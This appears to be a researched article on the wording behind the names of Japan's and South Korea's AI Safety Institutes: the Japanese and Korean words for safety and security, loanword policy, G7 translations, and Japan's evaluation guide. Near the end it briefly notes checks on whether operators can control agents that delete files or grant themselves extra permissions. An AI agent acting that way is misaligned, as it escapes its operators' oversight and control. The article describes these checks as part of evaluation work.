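# How Japan and South Korea Named Their AI Safety Institutes

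## The words for safety and security in Japanese and Korean

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, develops ways of testing AI systems and advises its government on both. Japan founded one in February 2024 and South Korea in November 2024, and both are called the AI Safety Institute in English. The Japanese name uses *sēfuti* (セーフティ), the English word "safety" written in Japanese script, while the Korean name uses *anjeon* (안전), the ordinary Korean word for safety.

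Japanese also has an ordinary word, *anzen* (安全). It comes from the same two Chinese characters as the Korean *anjeon* but is pronounced differently. The founders of the Japanese institute could have used this exact counterpart of the Korean term, but they chose the English one. Neither government seems to have explained its choice in public, so any account of the reasons has to start from what the available words meant and what advice officials in each country already had about foreign words.

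### Three layers of vocabulary

Japanese and Korean vocabularies each have three layers. The oldest consists of native words, such as Japanese *mamoru* and Korean *jikida*, both meaning "to protect". The second is a very large stock of words made from Chinese characters, which linguists call Sino-Japanese and Sino-Korean words. Some were imported from China, and others were coined in Japan or Korea. The newest layer consists of words borrowed from Western languages, nowadays mostly English.

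Karashima's *日本社会の「安全」の受け止め方の変化* ("Changes in how Japanese society perceives *anzen*") traces the same sequence for Japanese words about safety. The language first had native words but no writing, then adopted Chinese characters, and later gained many translated and newly coined words to take in Western science and technology. A companion article under the same title compares three dictionaries compiled by foreigners: the Jesuits' (1603), W. H. Medhurst's (1830) and J. C. Hepburn's (1867). It concludes that old Japanese, Chinese and modern Western ways of thinking coexist in the language, and that this is a considerable handicap when people discuss safety.

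*Anzen* and *anjeon* belong to the middle layer, so they are "native" only in the loose sense that "safety" is native to English. "Safety" came from Latin through French so long ago that nobody hears it as foreign. *Anzen* and *anjeon* differ from *sēfuti* in being older and more familiar.

Japanese writers normally put Sino-Japanese words in characters and Western loanwords in katakana, a separate syllabic script, so a reader can tell at a glance that セーフティ is foreign and 安全 is not. Korean writers use one alphabet, Hangul, for nearly everything, so only the sound distinguishes the English loanword 세이프티 (*seipeuti*) from 안전 (*anjeon*).

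Some of the resemblance between Korean and Japanese official vocabulary has political causes. Kwon and Heo (2026) study Japanese influence on Korean legal and administrative language in *근현대 일본어의 영향력과 법률ㆍ행정 분야에서의 한국어 침식과 그 영향*. They date Korea's modern legal system from the reforms of 1894, when Japan's influence was already strong, and add that law and administration were conducted in Japanese under colonial rule. This helps explain why the two bureaucracies share so many terms based on Chinese characters, though it does not show when or how *anjeon* took on its modern sense.

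### Where the boundaries fall

The usual words for five related ideas are these. The characters behind each Korean word stand in brackets, although Koreans rarely write them now.

| Idea | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | *anzen* 安全; as a loanword, *sēfuti* セーフティ | *anjeon* 안전 (安全) |
| Safety as a property of a product or system | *anzensei* 安全性 | *anjeonseong* 안전성 (安全性) |
| Information security | *jōhō sekyuriti* 情報セキュリティ | *jeongbo boan* 정보 보안 (情報保安) |
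| National security | *anzen hoshō* 安全保障 | *anbo* 안보 (安保) |
| Peace of mind | *anshin* 安心 | *ansim* 안심 (安心) |

English "security" covers passwords, airport searches and armies. The loanword *sekyuriti* has much the same range in Japanese, according to *「外来語」言い換え提案* ("Proposals for replacing loanwords", 2006), the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics' list of plainer equivalents for 176 loanwords. No single older Japanese word matches it, and the list replaces three compounds of *sekyuriti* in three different ways: "cybersecurity" becomes the *anzensei* of internet society, "home security" becomes household *bōhan* (crime prevention), and "national security" becomes *kokka anzen hoshō* (*kokka* means "state").

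Two of those three contain *anzen*, the Japanese word for safety. The term for national security, *anzen hoshō*, literally means "guarantee of safety". It can also be used outside defence. For example, the same compendium gives *anzen hoshō seido*, a "safety-guarantee system", as one way of explaining the social safety net. But a newspaper reader who sees *anzen hoshō* will usually think of treaties and armed forces.

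Korean distinguishes safety from security more clearly than Japanese does. *Boan* means protecting information, systems or premises, *anbo* means national security, and neither visibly contains *anjeon* (safety). But *anbo* is a contraction of *anjeon bojang*, the same four characters as *anzen hoshō*. Japanese speakers make the same contraction, *anpo*, best known as the short name of the security treaty with the United States. *Boan* also has a Japanese counterpart, *hoan* (保安), which the National Institute lists among the possible substitutes for *sekyuriti*. Both languages therefore have the same words available, but Koreans made 保安 their everyday word for computer security, while the Japanese adopted the English term.

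Loanwords are common throughout Japanese writing on information security. In *情報セキュリティ・情報モラル教育に関わる日本語の用語の分析*, Hamada collected 564 terms about information security and online conduct from Japanese school and university textbooks and found that a very high share were loanwords. To computing specialists, *sēfuti* would have been one loanword among many, and the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which houses the Japanese institute, had used the word before 2024.

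Peace of mind belongs in the table because Japanese officials so often mention it together with safety. In *話し言葉のやさしい日本語の活用促進に関する会議（第１回）議事概要*, the minutes of a meeting on plain spoken Japanese, Japan's Immigration Services Agency (2022) explained that foreign residents need notices they can understand so that they can live in *anzen* and with *anshin*. *Anzen* is a condition of the world, while *anshin* is a state of mind. English translations tend to lose this distinction, and the pair is commonly translated as "safe and secure", although neither word concerns security. The same happens with the Korean equivalent, *ansim*. *Say "Core Scene" Instead of "Key Visual"*, an English-language news item from Asia Economy (2020), explained an "*ansim* screen" as a "safety screen".

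### The international definitions

The standard engineering definitions of the English words "safety" and "security" come from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* ("Definition and Scope of AI Safety"), by Yoo, Noh and Cho, gives them in English and Korean side by side. Noh and Cho work at the Korean AI Safety Institute, and Yoo works at South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute.

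ISO/IEC defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A system is therefore safe when its remaining risk is below the level somebody has decided is tolerable. Security is the degree to which a product or system protects information and data, so that people and other systems get only the access that fits their type and level of authorisation. A medical chatbot that recommends fatal doses but whose records no intruder can reach would meet the definition of security but not that of safety. The security definition does not cover airport searches or national defence.

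In Korean the safety definition reads *suyonghal su eomneun wiheom-eurobuteo-ui jayu*, "freedom from risk that one cannot accept", which is slightly closer to "unacceptable" than to "intolerable". The headwords are *anjeonseong* for safety and *boanseong* for security. Both end in *-seong*, a suffix that turns a noun into a property, which suits a standard about products. A Japanese version of the safety definition could be *kyoyō dekinai risuku ga nai koto*, "the absence of risk that one cannot tolerate", under the headword *anzen*. It also contains a loanword, *risuku*, from English "risk". The security definition would most naturally go under *sekyuriti*. These Japanese versions are working translations, not the text of a Japanese standard.

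Such definitions have not settled Korean usage. Yoo and colleagues report that there is no agreed concept of AI safety and that people confuse the term with trustworthiness, ethics, accountability, robustness and *boan*. Their own paper uses AI *anjeon* in its title but AI *anjeonseong* for the summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Readers who don't know Korean may also confuse *anjeonseong* with *anjeongseong* (안정성), the word for "reliability" in the paper's glossary, which differs by one letter.

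They propose their own distinction between a narrow and a broad sense of AI *anjeon*. In the narrow sense, it is a technical standard under which developers remove hazards and build in safeguards, with attention to bias, explainability, robustness and transparency. In the broad sense, it means being adequately prepared, both technically and institutionally, for everything that may go wrong, including misuse by users, harm to society and the liability of the companies involved. They use AI *boan* to mean protecting an AI system against cyberattack or the theft of its code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A Korean statute has since defined AI safety.

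The breadth of *anjeon* comes partly from everyday speech. The dictionary senses that Yoo and colleagues cite include a mind at ease and a body unharmed, so the word partly overlaps with *ansim*. It has also long been used in regulation. They list railways, aircraft, nuclear plants, food, medicines and building sites as fields with their own *anjeon*, and putting "AI" in front of the word adds AI to that list. *Anzen* would have had much the same effect in Japanese.

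### Official advice on loanwords in Japan

The 2006 compendium came from a committee that the National Institute set up in August 2002. *大規模コーパスを活用した外来語表記のゆれの調査*, a study of how loanword spellings vary, credits the project to the personal backing of then prime minister Koizumi Jun'ichirō. The committee selected difficult loanwords from ministry white papers, municipal newsletters and newspapers, used surveys to estimate how many people understood each one, and issued its proposals in four rounds between April 2003 and March 2006. It complained that public bodies seemed to put writers' convenience ahead of readers' understanding.

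The committee's first suggestion for replacing *sekyuriti* was *anzen*. Between half and three quarters of the public understood the loanword, but fewer than half of people aged sixty and over did. The committee warned that readers might find *anzen* too broad, in which case writers should use a more specific term, such as preventing intrusion, keeping secrets or *anzen hoshō*. It also judged that *sekyuriti* was becoming established in Japanese and could often be kept.

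For "safety net" the committee proposed *anzen-mō*, which uses the Sino-Japanese word for "net" instead of the English one. Fewer than half of the public understood the borrowed *sēfutī netto*, and fewer than a quarter of people aged sixty and over did. *Sēfuti* by itself, the term later used in the institute's name, is not among the 176 words, so the committee never ruled on it. One can only argue by analogy that it would have preferred *anzen*.

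The analogy is fair, but two of the committee's general remarks weigh against it. The committee stressed that its equivalents were for loanwords as Japanese people use them, which may differ from the English originals. For example, it said that "virtual" means "simulated" in Japanese, while the English adjective means "in effect". It also accepted that replacing a specialist term can blur the concept, and that writers may do better to keep the loanword and explain it, as with "nanotechnology". An official who wanted *sēfuti* for a technical field could have quoted that advice. None of the committee's advice was binding, since it left each public body to its own guidelines.

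A 1991 cabinet notice sets out how to spell loanwords in Japanese. The National Institute followed it and wrote *sekyuritī* and *sēfutī* with a long final vowel. The AI institute's name uses *sēfuti*, with the short final vowel common in Japanese engineers' spelling.

Concern for plain language continued after the committee. Officials at the 2022 meeting traced the movement for "plain Japanese" to the Hanshin-Awaji earthquake of 1995, after which people looked for a quick way to get emergency information to foreign residents. The Immigration Services Agency cited a finding that 76 per cent of foreign residents chose plain Japanese as a language they would like to receive information in. Using an English word in the name of a government body therefore went against some official advice, but it was not prohibited.

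### Official advice on loanwords in South Korea

Korean language policy relied more on legislation. *국어기본법 시행의 의의* (Kim, 2005), an account by an official of the National Institute of Korean Language, traces it to a single-article law of 1948 that required official documents to be in Hangul, with Chinese characters alongside for the time being. The government announced a fuller statute on Hangul Day in 2002 and promulgated it in January 2005.

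Article 14 of South Korea's *Framework Act on Korean Language*, in its 2019 version, requires public institutions to write official documents in Hangul, using terms and sentences that ordinary citizens can easily understand. Chinese characters and foreign letters may appear only in parentheses, and only in cases set by presidential decree. Every state agency and local government must appoint a Korean language officer. Ministries must have councils to standardise technical terms, and the government's five-year language plans must cover the "purification" of Korean.

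The requirement to use Hangul does not by itself keep English out, because English words can be written in Hangul. *Plain language movement protects the right to know*, an essay from a Korean language campaign group, complains that documents written after 2005 contain such words. The pressure against loanwords came mainly from the demand for intelligible terms and from considerable official irritation. In 2005 Park, in *'우리말 다듬기'사이트의 운영 내용 및 성과*, an article on the language institute's word-replacement website, protested that Korean had surrendered the best room in the house to foreign words. In March 2018 the president complained to his cabinet about English in statutes and meetings, saying that new terms arrived daily and were hard to keep up with. The government's information disclosure policy division printed his remarks at the start of *쉽고 바른 공공언어 사용을 위한 공문서 용어 개선․정착 추진계획* (2018), its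 plan to clean up official vocabulary.

Government bodies at several levels then drew up lists of replacement words. The culture ministry and the language institute recommended replacements for new terms as they appeared. In April 2020, Lee's *Say "Jihawweb" Instead of "Dark Web"* reported their replacement for "dark web", *jiha-web* ("underground web"), which is itself half English. Gyeonggi Province (2021), which surrounds Seoul, chose 55 terms in its public documents to replace, including difficult Chinese-character words.

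The guidance for statutes is more exact. The South Korean government has a manual on writing intelligible laws, which was in its tenth edition by December 2023. According to its vocabulary chapter, *용어편*, drafters should in principle avoid foreign words but may use those that are common in daily life and easy to understand. They should replace difficult Sino-Korean words with native or easier Sino-Korean ones, and Japanese-style words with plain Korean equivalents where these exist.

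The accompanying list, *정비 권고 용어* ("Terms recommended for revision"), replaces "governance" with *hyeopchi* or *min-gwan hyeomnyeok* ("public-private cooperation") and "guideline" with *gijun* or *jichim*, all of them Sino-Korean. The recommended replacement for an obscure legal term meaning "seaworthiness" begins with *anjeon*, and the one for a term about guarding prisoners contains *boan*. Korean drafters therefore regard both *anjeon* and *boan* as the kind of plain words that should replace difficult ones.

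Using *anjeon* in a Korean institute's name follows all this guidance, but the guidance may have had little influence on the choice. Korean regulators had used *anjeon* for decades when discussing trains and medicines, and would probably have used it for AI even without a language law.

### Translating "AI safety and security"

The phrase "the safety and security of AI" is common in English policy documents, but a translator must first decide what each half means. In Japanese, mechanically applying the National Institute's first suggestion for "security" gives *AI no anzen to anzen*, "the safety and safety of AI", which avoids loanwords but is useless. The obvious fix is *AI no anzensei to sekyuriti*, which any Japanese official would understand and which keeps the two halves distinct. However, it emphasises engineering, because *anzensei* is a property that a system has or lacks and *sekyuriti*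 suggests networks and passwords. Social harms and national defence both become less prominent.

*AI no sēfuti to sekyuriti* keeps the symmetry of the English, with one loanword for each English word. This is convenient for readers who work with foreign counterparts and want "safety" to mean whatever those counterparts mean by it. For other readers, *sēfuti* does not suggest being out of danger as quickly as *anzen* does. If "security" in the original refers to weapons or hostile states, the translator needs *AI no anzen to anzen hoshō*. This is accurate, but repeating *anzen* makes the second term sound like an extension of the first.

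"AI safety and security" is easier to translate into Korean. *AI anjeon-gwa boan* is short, uses only familiar words apart from "AI", and matches the distinction that Yoo and colleagues draw. However, it limits "security" to information security, where the English may have been vague on purpose. *AI anjeonseong-gwa boanseong* follows the ISO/IEC headwords and would suit a technical standard, but it is too narrow to name a research field or a policy because it refers only to properties. *AI anjeon-gwa anbo* conveys the geopolitical sense. A Korean reader sees two separate subjects in it, but an English reader of the back-translation may see "safety and security" again, with no sign that the Korean word for "security" has changed.

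A translator could also write *AI seipeuti-wa sikyuriti*, entirely in Hangul. The two terms would be symmetrical, like the Japanese loanwords, but the script would not mark them as foreign as katakana does. They would give a Korean reader no more information than *anjeon* and *boan*.

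## How Japan's institute got its name, 2023 to February 2024

Japanese officials had to translate "safe" and "secure" side by side for the Hiroshima AI Process, some months before they had an institute to name. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio proposed the process, a set of talks on generative AI, at the G7 summit in May 2023. On 30 October the G7 leaders published a statement, guiding principles and a code of conduct for the developers of advanced AI systems.

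### "Secure" becomes peace of mind

In their 2023 statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 leaders looked forward to "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". The provisional Japanese translation renders the three adjectives as 安全、安心で信頼できる (*anzen, anshin de shinrai dekiru*). "Safe" became *anzen*, "secure" became *anshin*, or peace of mind, and "trustworthy" became *shinrai dekiru*, or "able to be trusted".

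This is a loose translation, because a system's security differs from its users' peace of mind. If thieves copy a model's weights without anyone noticing, the system is insecure but its users remain at ease. Users may also be nervous about a chatbot that is well defended.

The translators knew the usual equivalent of "secure", *sekyuriti*. The English version of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* opens with the same three adjectives, and the Japanese foreign ministry's translation again has *anshin* for "secure". In the instructions to developers, however, the ministry used *sekyuriti*. Developers should test systems with the aim of making them trustworthy, safe and secure (*shinraisei, anzensei, sekyuriti*), and under the sixth action they should have strong *sekyuriti* controls against cyberattacks, physical intrusion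 and insiders. The ministry also used *anzen* where the danger is plainly a break-in. For example, developers should keep model weights in an *anzen* environment with restricted access, so that nobody can obtain or release them without permission.

The G7 later added guiding principles for all AI actors, which restate the slogan as nouns. In the Japanese text, developers, providers and users have different responsibilities for the *anzensei* (safety), *anshin* (peace of mind) and *shinraisei* (trustworthiness) of AI. A company could thus be responsible for peace of mind, although *sekyuriti* (security) reappears later in the principles on cyber defences and research.

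The most likely reason for *anshin* is that *anzen* and *anshin* are a stock pair in Japanese policy writing. The order of the two words supports this. In December 2023 the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) put *anshin* first when it referred to President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in an urgent proposal on AI safety (2023). The Cabinet Office did the same two months later when it quoted the American commerce secretary in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), a paper on the new institute's plans. Read word for word, these versions would translate "safe" as peace of mind. The LDP also had another translation of "secure" available, since the same sentence uses the loanword *sekyua* in the title of an international guideline on "secure AI system development".

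The institute has also translated the pair into English. In mid-2024 it described its purpose as promoting the *anzen anshin* use of AI, which is "safe and secure use" in the English version of its presentation, AISI Japan's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*. Murakami Akiko, the institute's first director, distinguished the two words for a Japanese audience in a 2025 presentation, *AIのリスクと安全性* ("The risks and safety of AI"). She concluded that people need technical means of using AI safely and enough information to use it without anxiety. The English word "secure" does not readily suggest the second need.

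### Two names for the British summit

The leaders' statement also mentions the "AI Safety Summit" (*AI anzensei samitto*, AI安全性サミット) that Britain was about to host. Kishida attended online on 2 November, according to *AI Safety Summit* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023). Five days later, the foreign and communications ministries used the same Japanese name in a joint paper on the G7 statement.

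The institute prefers *AI sēfuti samitto*. Murakami used that name in her October 2024 presentation, *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介* ("AI safety in support of Japan's AI strategy, and an introduction to the AI Safety Institute"), and the institute used it again in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025).

The documents do not divide neatly between diplomats using the Japanese word and AI specialists using the English one. A member of the government's AI Strategy Council who had attended the summit was already calling it the *sēfuti samitto* in December 2023. In February 2024 the Cabinet Office and the institute itself went back to *anzensei samitto* in their joint paper on the institute's plans. In one sentence they wrote that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had used the AI *anzensei* summit to announce an AI *sēfuti* institute, although both names contain the word "Safety"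 in English.

### From *anzen kenkyūjo* to *sēfuti insutityūto*

A more conventional Japanese name was in use just before the government announced the institute. On 14 December 2023 the LDP's digital policy group asked the government to create an *AI anzen kenkyūjo* (AI安全研究所), literally an "AI safety research institute". The LDP used the same name for the new British and American institutes. The proposed institute would draw on several ministries and on experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI. It would set standards, study the *anzensei* of AI, train people for AI governance and work closely with its counterparts abroad.

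A week later, on 21 December, the AI Strategy Council held its seventh meeting, a 25-minute session at the prime minister's office. Most of the discussion concerned the Hiroshima documents and draft guidelines for businesses, and the minutes contain no debate about an institute or its name. In his closing remarks, Kishida spoke of growing international awareness of *anzensei* and mentioned the bodies that Britain and the United States had created to research it. He said Japan needed a body to study methods of evaluating *anzensei* and to draw up standards. After using the Japanese word three times, he announced that the government would establish an *AI sēfutī insutityūto* around January.

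No document shows what happened to the LDP's name that week. The government may have rejected it, or officials may already have settled on the English name, in which case the party's writers had only translated it.

The institute opened on 14 February 2024, slightly later than Kishida had planned. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), the English version of a joint release by the economy ministry (METI), the Cabinet Office and IPA, uses "AI safety" for both the subject and the institute's name. A Japanese paper that the Cabinet Office issued the same month opens with almost the same sentences, but uses two words where the English has one. According to the paper, in view of growing international interest in the *anzensei* of AI, Japan had founded an AI *sēfuti* institute to examine ways of evaluating *anzensei*, as the United States and Britain had done. The paper always calls the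 subject *anzensei* and uses *sēfuti* only in the names of the three institutes and an American consortium.

The people in charge talked in the same way when the ministries involved held their first liaison meeting on 29 February. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024), record the opening speeches. Takaichi Sanae, the minister for science and technology policy, gave the institute's full name and then switched to the acronym AISI. She described its work as research on *anzensei* that mattered for the public's *anshin* and *anzen*. Murakami also spoke of the *anzensei* of AI, and hoped that people in Japan would be able to use the most advanced technology with peace of mind.

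Within a few months *sēfuti* had spread beyond the institute's name. In its mid-2024 presentation *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, AISI Japan described itself as Japan's hub for AI *sēfuti* and promised surveys on AI *sēfuti*. In February the Cabinet Office had used *anzensei* to translate Britain's ambition to be a global hub. *Anzensei* still appeared in the presentation's numbered list of tasks and remained the normal word elsewhere in government. Kishida spoke of evaluating *anzensei* in his video message to the Seoul summit in May, and a METI research plan of January 2025 was for a programme on ensuring AI *anzensei*. In government papers, at least, *sēfuti* seems to have been used in the institute's name before it was used for the field.

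### "Institute", the spellings and the acronym

The second half of the name is as unusual as the first. Japanese public bodies that use "Institute" in English normally use *kenkyūjo* (研究所, "research institute") or *kikō* (機構, "organisation") in Japanese. Two of the institute's partners, the National Institute of Informatics and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, are *kenkyūjo*. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology is a *kenkyū kikō* ("research organisation"). IPA, the host, is also a *kikō*, though its English name uses "Agency".

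Japanese officials also translate "institute" in the names of foreign bodies. In a sentence mentioning both the American AI Safety Institute and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cabinet Office translated "Institute" as *kenkyūjo* in the parent's name but transliterated it as *insutityūto* in the AI Safety Institute's.

The Japanese name contains no Sino-Japanese words, only two Latin letters and two English nouns in katakana. Its spelling varies, even within the institute. The standard form is AIセーフティ・インスティテュート, with a short final vowel in *sēfuti* and a dot between the nouns. Kishida's version in the council minutes, セーフティー, ends in a long vowel. Murakami used the long vowel and left out the dot in the title of a July 2025 presentation, *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* ("AI safety developments around the world and the AI Safety Institute"), but used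 the standard form on the slides. That title also contains both words for safety, *anzensei* for the worldwide subject and *sēfutī* for the Japanese body. The institute's web page for its first annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート2024*, uses インスティチュート (*insutichūto*), a different approximation of the English "-tute", and also omits the dot.

These variants all mean the same thing, but they make the institute harder to find with a search engine. A name in kanji would have avoided this, since 安全研究所 has only one normal spelling.

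Japanese readers might well pronounce "AISI" as four separate letters, *ē-ai-esu-ai*, so the institute printed a note on its presentations giving the pronunciation as *eishī* (エイシー), which sounds like the English letters "A.C." The note appears on the mid-2024 presentation, on Murakami's slides of October 2024 and on the institute's presentation of 1 May 2025, but not on her July 2025 slides. In English the institute has also called itself J-AISI, which distinguishes it from the British and American bodies with the same initials.

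### Testing four explanations

Kishida's announcement, the launch documents, the first liaison meeting and Murakami's presentations gave no reason for the name. Four explanations are plausible enough to test. Several other Japanese safety bodies use the word *anzen* ("safety") in their names, including the *Shokuhin Anzen Iinkai* (Food Safety Commission) and the *Un'yu Anzen Iinkai* (Japan Transport Safety Board), which covers accidents on railways, ships and aircraft. The closest parallel is the *Rōdō Anzen Eisei Sōgō Kenkyūjo* (National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health), whose founders also had to match the English words "safety" and "institute" and chose *anzen* and *kenkyūjo*.

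The evidence is against the idea that Japan avoided the word *kenkyūjo* because it implies that the institute does research. The institute has stated repeatedly that it does not carry out research and development itself, but this explicit disclaimer appears in its mid-2024 presentation, months after Kishida announced the name. In his announcement, Kishida described a body that would study evaluation methods, and his word for "study" was *kenkyū*, the first part of *kenkyūjo*. By February the official task list used the more modest *chōsa* ("surveys") and *kentō* ("examination"). Officials also did not reserve *insutityūto* for bodies that do no research. The Cabinet Office, for example, used it for the British institute while noting that the institute would do fundamental research.

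The wish to avoid *kenkyūjo* could explain only half the name. The founders could have avoided it with *AI anzen sentā* ("AI safety centre"). *Sentā* is a common loanword, and the government already used it in the name of its cybersecurity centre. At most, the institute's limited role made officials comfortable with a name they had chosen for other reasons.

**IPA's engineering vocabulary.** IPA often paired the loanwords *sēfuti* and *sekyuriti* well before 2024. Both appear in the title of its 2015 introduction to designing connected products, *つながる世界のセーフティ＆セキュリティ設計入門*. The pair is convenient in engineering because *sēfuti* can mean protection against accidents and *sekyuriti* protection against attackers. The day after the institute's launch, IPA had a web page whose heading, "Security and safety for AI", also used both loanwords.

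Kishida did not mention IPA when he announced the name, and nothing in the council minutes connects the agency with the choice. He also used a long final vowel, セーフティー, whereas the engineers' spelling is セーフティ. The short vowel first appeared at the launch in February, when IPA was the host. IPA's habits may therefore explain the shorter spelling, and they meant that the agency had no reason to find the word strange. They do not explain the choice of *insutityūto*, which is not in IPA's own name, or the absence of *sekyuriti* from the name of an institute that has a security team and had cybersecurity among its first tasks.

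There is some evidence that the breadth of the Japanese word *anzen* caused difficulties. In describing the American consortium's work on testing, the Cabinet Office referred to systems that are *anzen de anzensei no takai*, "safe and highly safe", evidently an attempt at "safe and secure". A drafter who had struggled with such phrases might well have welcomed the loanword *sēfuti*.

The breadth of *anzen* was surely not why officials used the English word in the title, since they kept *anzensei* in the list of tasks, where an exact meaning matters more. In October 2024 Murakami treated *anzensei* as the equivalent of "Safety" and gave the ISO/IEC definition for it, so she evidently thought the Japanese word could be precise. The names of the food and transport bodies suggest the same, because the noun before *anzen* limits its meaning, and "AI" would have done so too.

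The founders gave the institute a broad remit despite the narrower word in its name. The mid-2024 presentation lists effects on society, governance, AI systems, content and data as its possible scope. According to AISI Japan's 2024 annual report, ten ministries and agencies and five affiliated bodies founded it jointly. They included the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat, so national security (*anzen hoshō*) was represented among the founders even though the institute's name omits *anzen*.

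**Copying the British and American names** is the explanation that fits the documents best. Officials borrowed "Institute" as well as "Safety", used the same katakana for the foreign institutes, and mentioned those institutes when they justified the Japanese one, as would be expected if they were copying. Kishida cited Britain and the United States immediately before he announced the name, and the first sentence of the February paper includes "as the United States and Britain had done". The same paper transliterates the names of other new foreign bodies, such as Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Copying would also explain why the tasks are in ordinary Japanese but the title is not, since the title is a foreign proper name.

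The case is still circumstantial. The phrase about the United States and Britain refers to founding an institute, and only by implication to naming one. Officials didn't need katakana to make the English names match, because a Japanese *AI anzen kenkyūjo* could have been the "AI Safety Institute" in English, just as other *kenkyūjo* are "institutes". The LDP had even made the names match in Japanese by calling all three bodies *anzen kenkyūjo*. The katakana mainly helped Japanese readers see at once that the new body was of the same kind as the ones in London and Washington. With so many ministries involved, some officials may also have had other reasons.

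## What Japan's institute put under the borrowed word, 2024 to 2026

The institute defined the main word in its name seven months after it opened. The definition appears in *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* ("Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety"), a handbook for companies that develop or supply AI systems. According to the institute's web page for the guide, the first version came out on 18 September 2024. A revision in March 2025 added checks for systems that process images, and another in July 2026 added checks for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. The wording of the definition is the same in all three versions.

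### One whole and six elements

The guide defines AI *sēfuti* as a state based on human-centred thinking, with several components. *Anzensei* and fairness reduce the societal risks of using AI, which include physical, psychological and economic risks, according to a note. Privacy protection prevents the improper use of personal information, and *sekyuriti* deals with vulnerabilities and outside attacks. Transparency means keeping systems verifiable and giving people appropriate information.

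The institute's definition of the English word comes mostly from Japanese sources. The institute credits the definition to the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications ministry and METI publish. It credits only the note on societal risks to the British institute's description of itself.

The institute chose six of the business guidelines' ten principles as the "important elements" of AI *sēfuti*. It left out education, fair competition and innovation, which the guidelines do not expect everyone in the supply chain to work on together. It also left out accountability, reasoning that companies achieve it by checking their measures on the six chosen principles and assigning responsibility for them.

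The table's last column shows how many of the guide's twelve evaluation perspectives, or areas to check, the institute connects with each element.

| Element | What it requires | Perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centredness (*ningen chūshin*) | Respect human rights, and let AI extend people's abilities and well-being | 5 |
| *Anzensei* | Do no harm to life, body, property, mind or the environment | 6 |
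| Fairness (*kōheisei*) | Try to remove unjust bias, and judge whether any unavoidable bias is acceptable | 3 |
| Privacy protection (*puraibashī hogo*) | Respect and protect privacy, and obey the relevant laws | 2 |
| Ensuring security (*sekyuriti kakuho*) | Stop tampering from changing or halting the AI's behaviour | 3 |
| Transparency (*tōmeisei*) | Keep systems verifiable, and give those affected reasonable information | 8 |

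*Anzensei* and *sekyuriti* are thus separate elements of AI *sēfuti*. Just after listing the six elements, the institute warns that *anzensei* is only one of them, evidently because it expected readers to confuse *anzensei* with AI *sēfuti* as a whole.

"AI *anzen*" would have blurred this distinction, because the whole would have been *anzen* and the part *anzensei*. The two words differ by a suffix, and the LDP had used both for the same subject in 2023. English has the same problem, since the translators had only "safety" for both the whole and the part. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) begins its definition of "AI Safety" with a state that maintains "safety and fairness", which makes safety a component of itself. Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the English edition of the guide, carries a request on its cover that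 readers consult the original for accuracy.

The distinction is useful, but it does not explain the name, which is older than the guide. The institute could also have made the distinction without the loanword, for example by using *anzen* for the whole and "prevention of harm" for the narrower element.

### What falls outside *anzensei*

The original ten perspectives cover harmful output, false information and manipulation, fairness and inclusion, high-risk or unintended uses, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. The two new ones cover agents' autonomous behaviour and their interactions with the outside world. To write the new ones, Japan AISI collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents, according to its summary of the revision, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版）概要* (2026).

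The institute connects only half of the twelve perspectives with *anzensei*. AI *sēfuti* also covers fairness and privacy. One fairness check, for example, is whether an image generator asked for pictures of people in a certain occupation produces a skewed mix of sexes, ages or races. One privacy check is whether a chatbot refuses to identify somebody from a photograph.

More surprisingly, the institute connects autonomous behaviour with human-centredness, security and transparency, but not with *anzensei*. The aim here is to keep agents from departing from their goals, and the checks include whether operators can observe and control an agent that deletes files or gives itself extra permissions. Many AI safety researchers would consider this close to the centre of their field. The institute explains that it marked only direct connections for agents, so an agent that went astray and injured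 somebody would still raise a question of *anzensei*. It did mark *anzensei* for the perspective on interactions with the outside world, which covers agents that operate machinery.

The guide covers a narrower range of effects than the definition, mainly those on a system's users and on the networks, databases and services the system can reach. The institute says that the effects of AI on society at large are important but that methods of evaluating them need further study.

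National security is not one of the six elements, but the tests for harmful output cover some security concerns, including whether a model will provide information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

### Two words for one field

The institute is less strict about wording outside the guide. AISI Japan updated its introductory slides on 1 July 2026, six days before the latest version of the guide came out. The slides use "AI *sēfuti*" 16 times and *anzensei* ten times, not counting the file's bookmarks.

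| Where the word occurs in the July 2026 slides | AI *sēfuti* | *Anzensei* |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's own name | 3 | 0 |
| Names of publications and working groups | 9 | 1 |
| Everywhere else | 4 | 9 |

*Sēfuti* appears mostly in names and *anzensei* in ordinary sentences, but there are exceptions, some within a single slide. The slide showing the institute's map of activities in the field is titled "activity map on AI *sēfuti*", while the text beside the title calls it an "activity map on the *anzensei* of AI". One slide describes the institute as Japan's central body for the *anzensei* of AI, and the next calls it the country's hub for AI *sēfuti*. Elsewhere, the slides describe the evaluation guide as a guide to assessing the *anzensei* of AI systems, which, taken literally, would be one of the guide's six elements.

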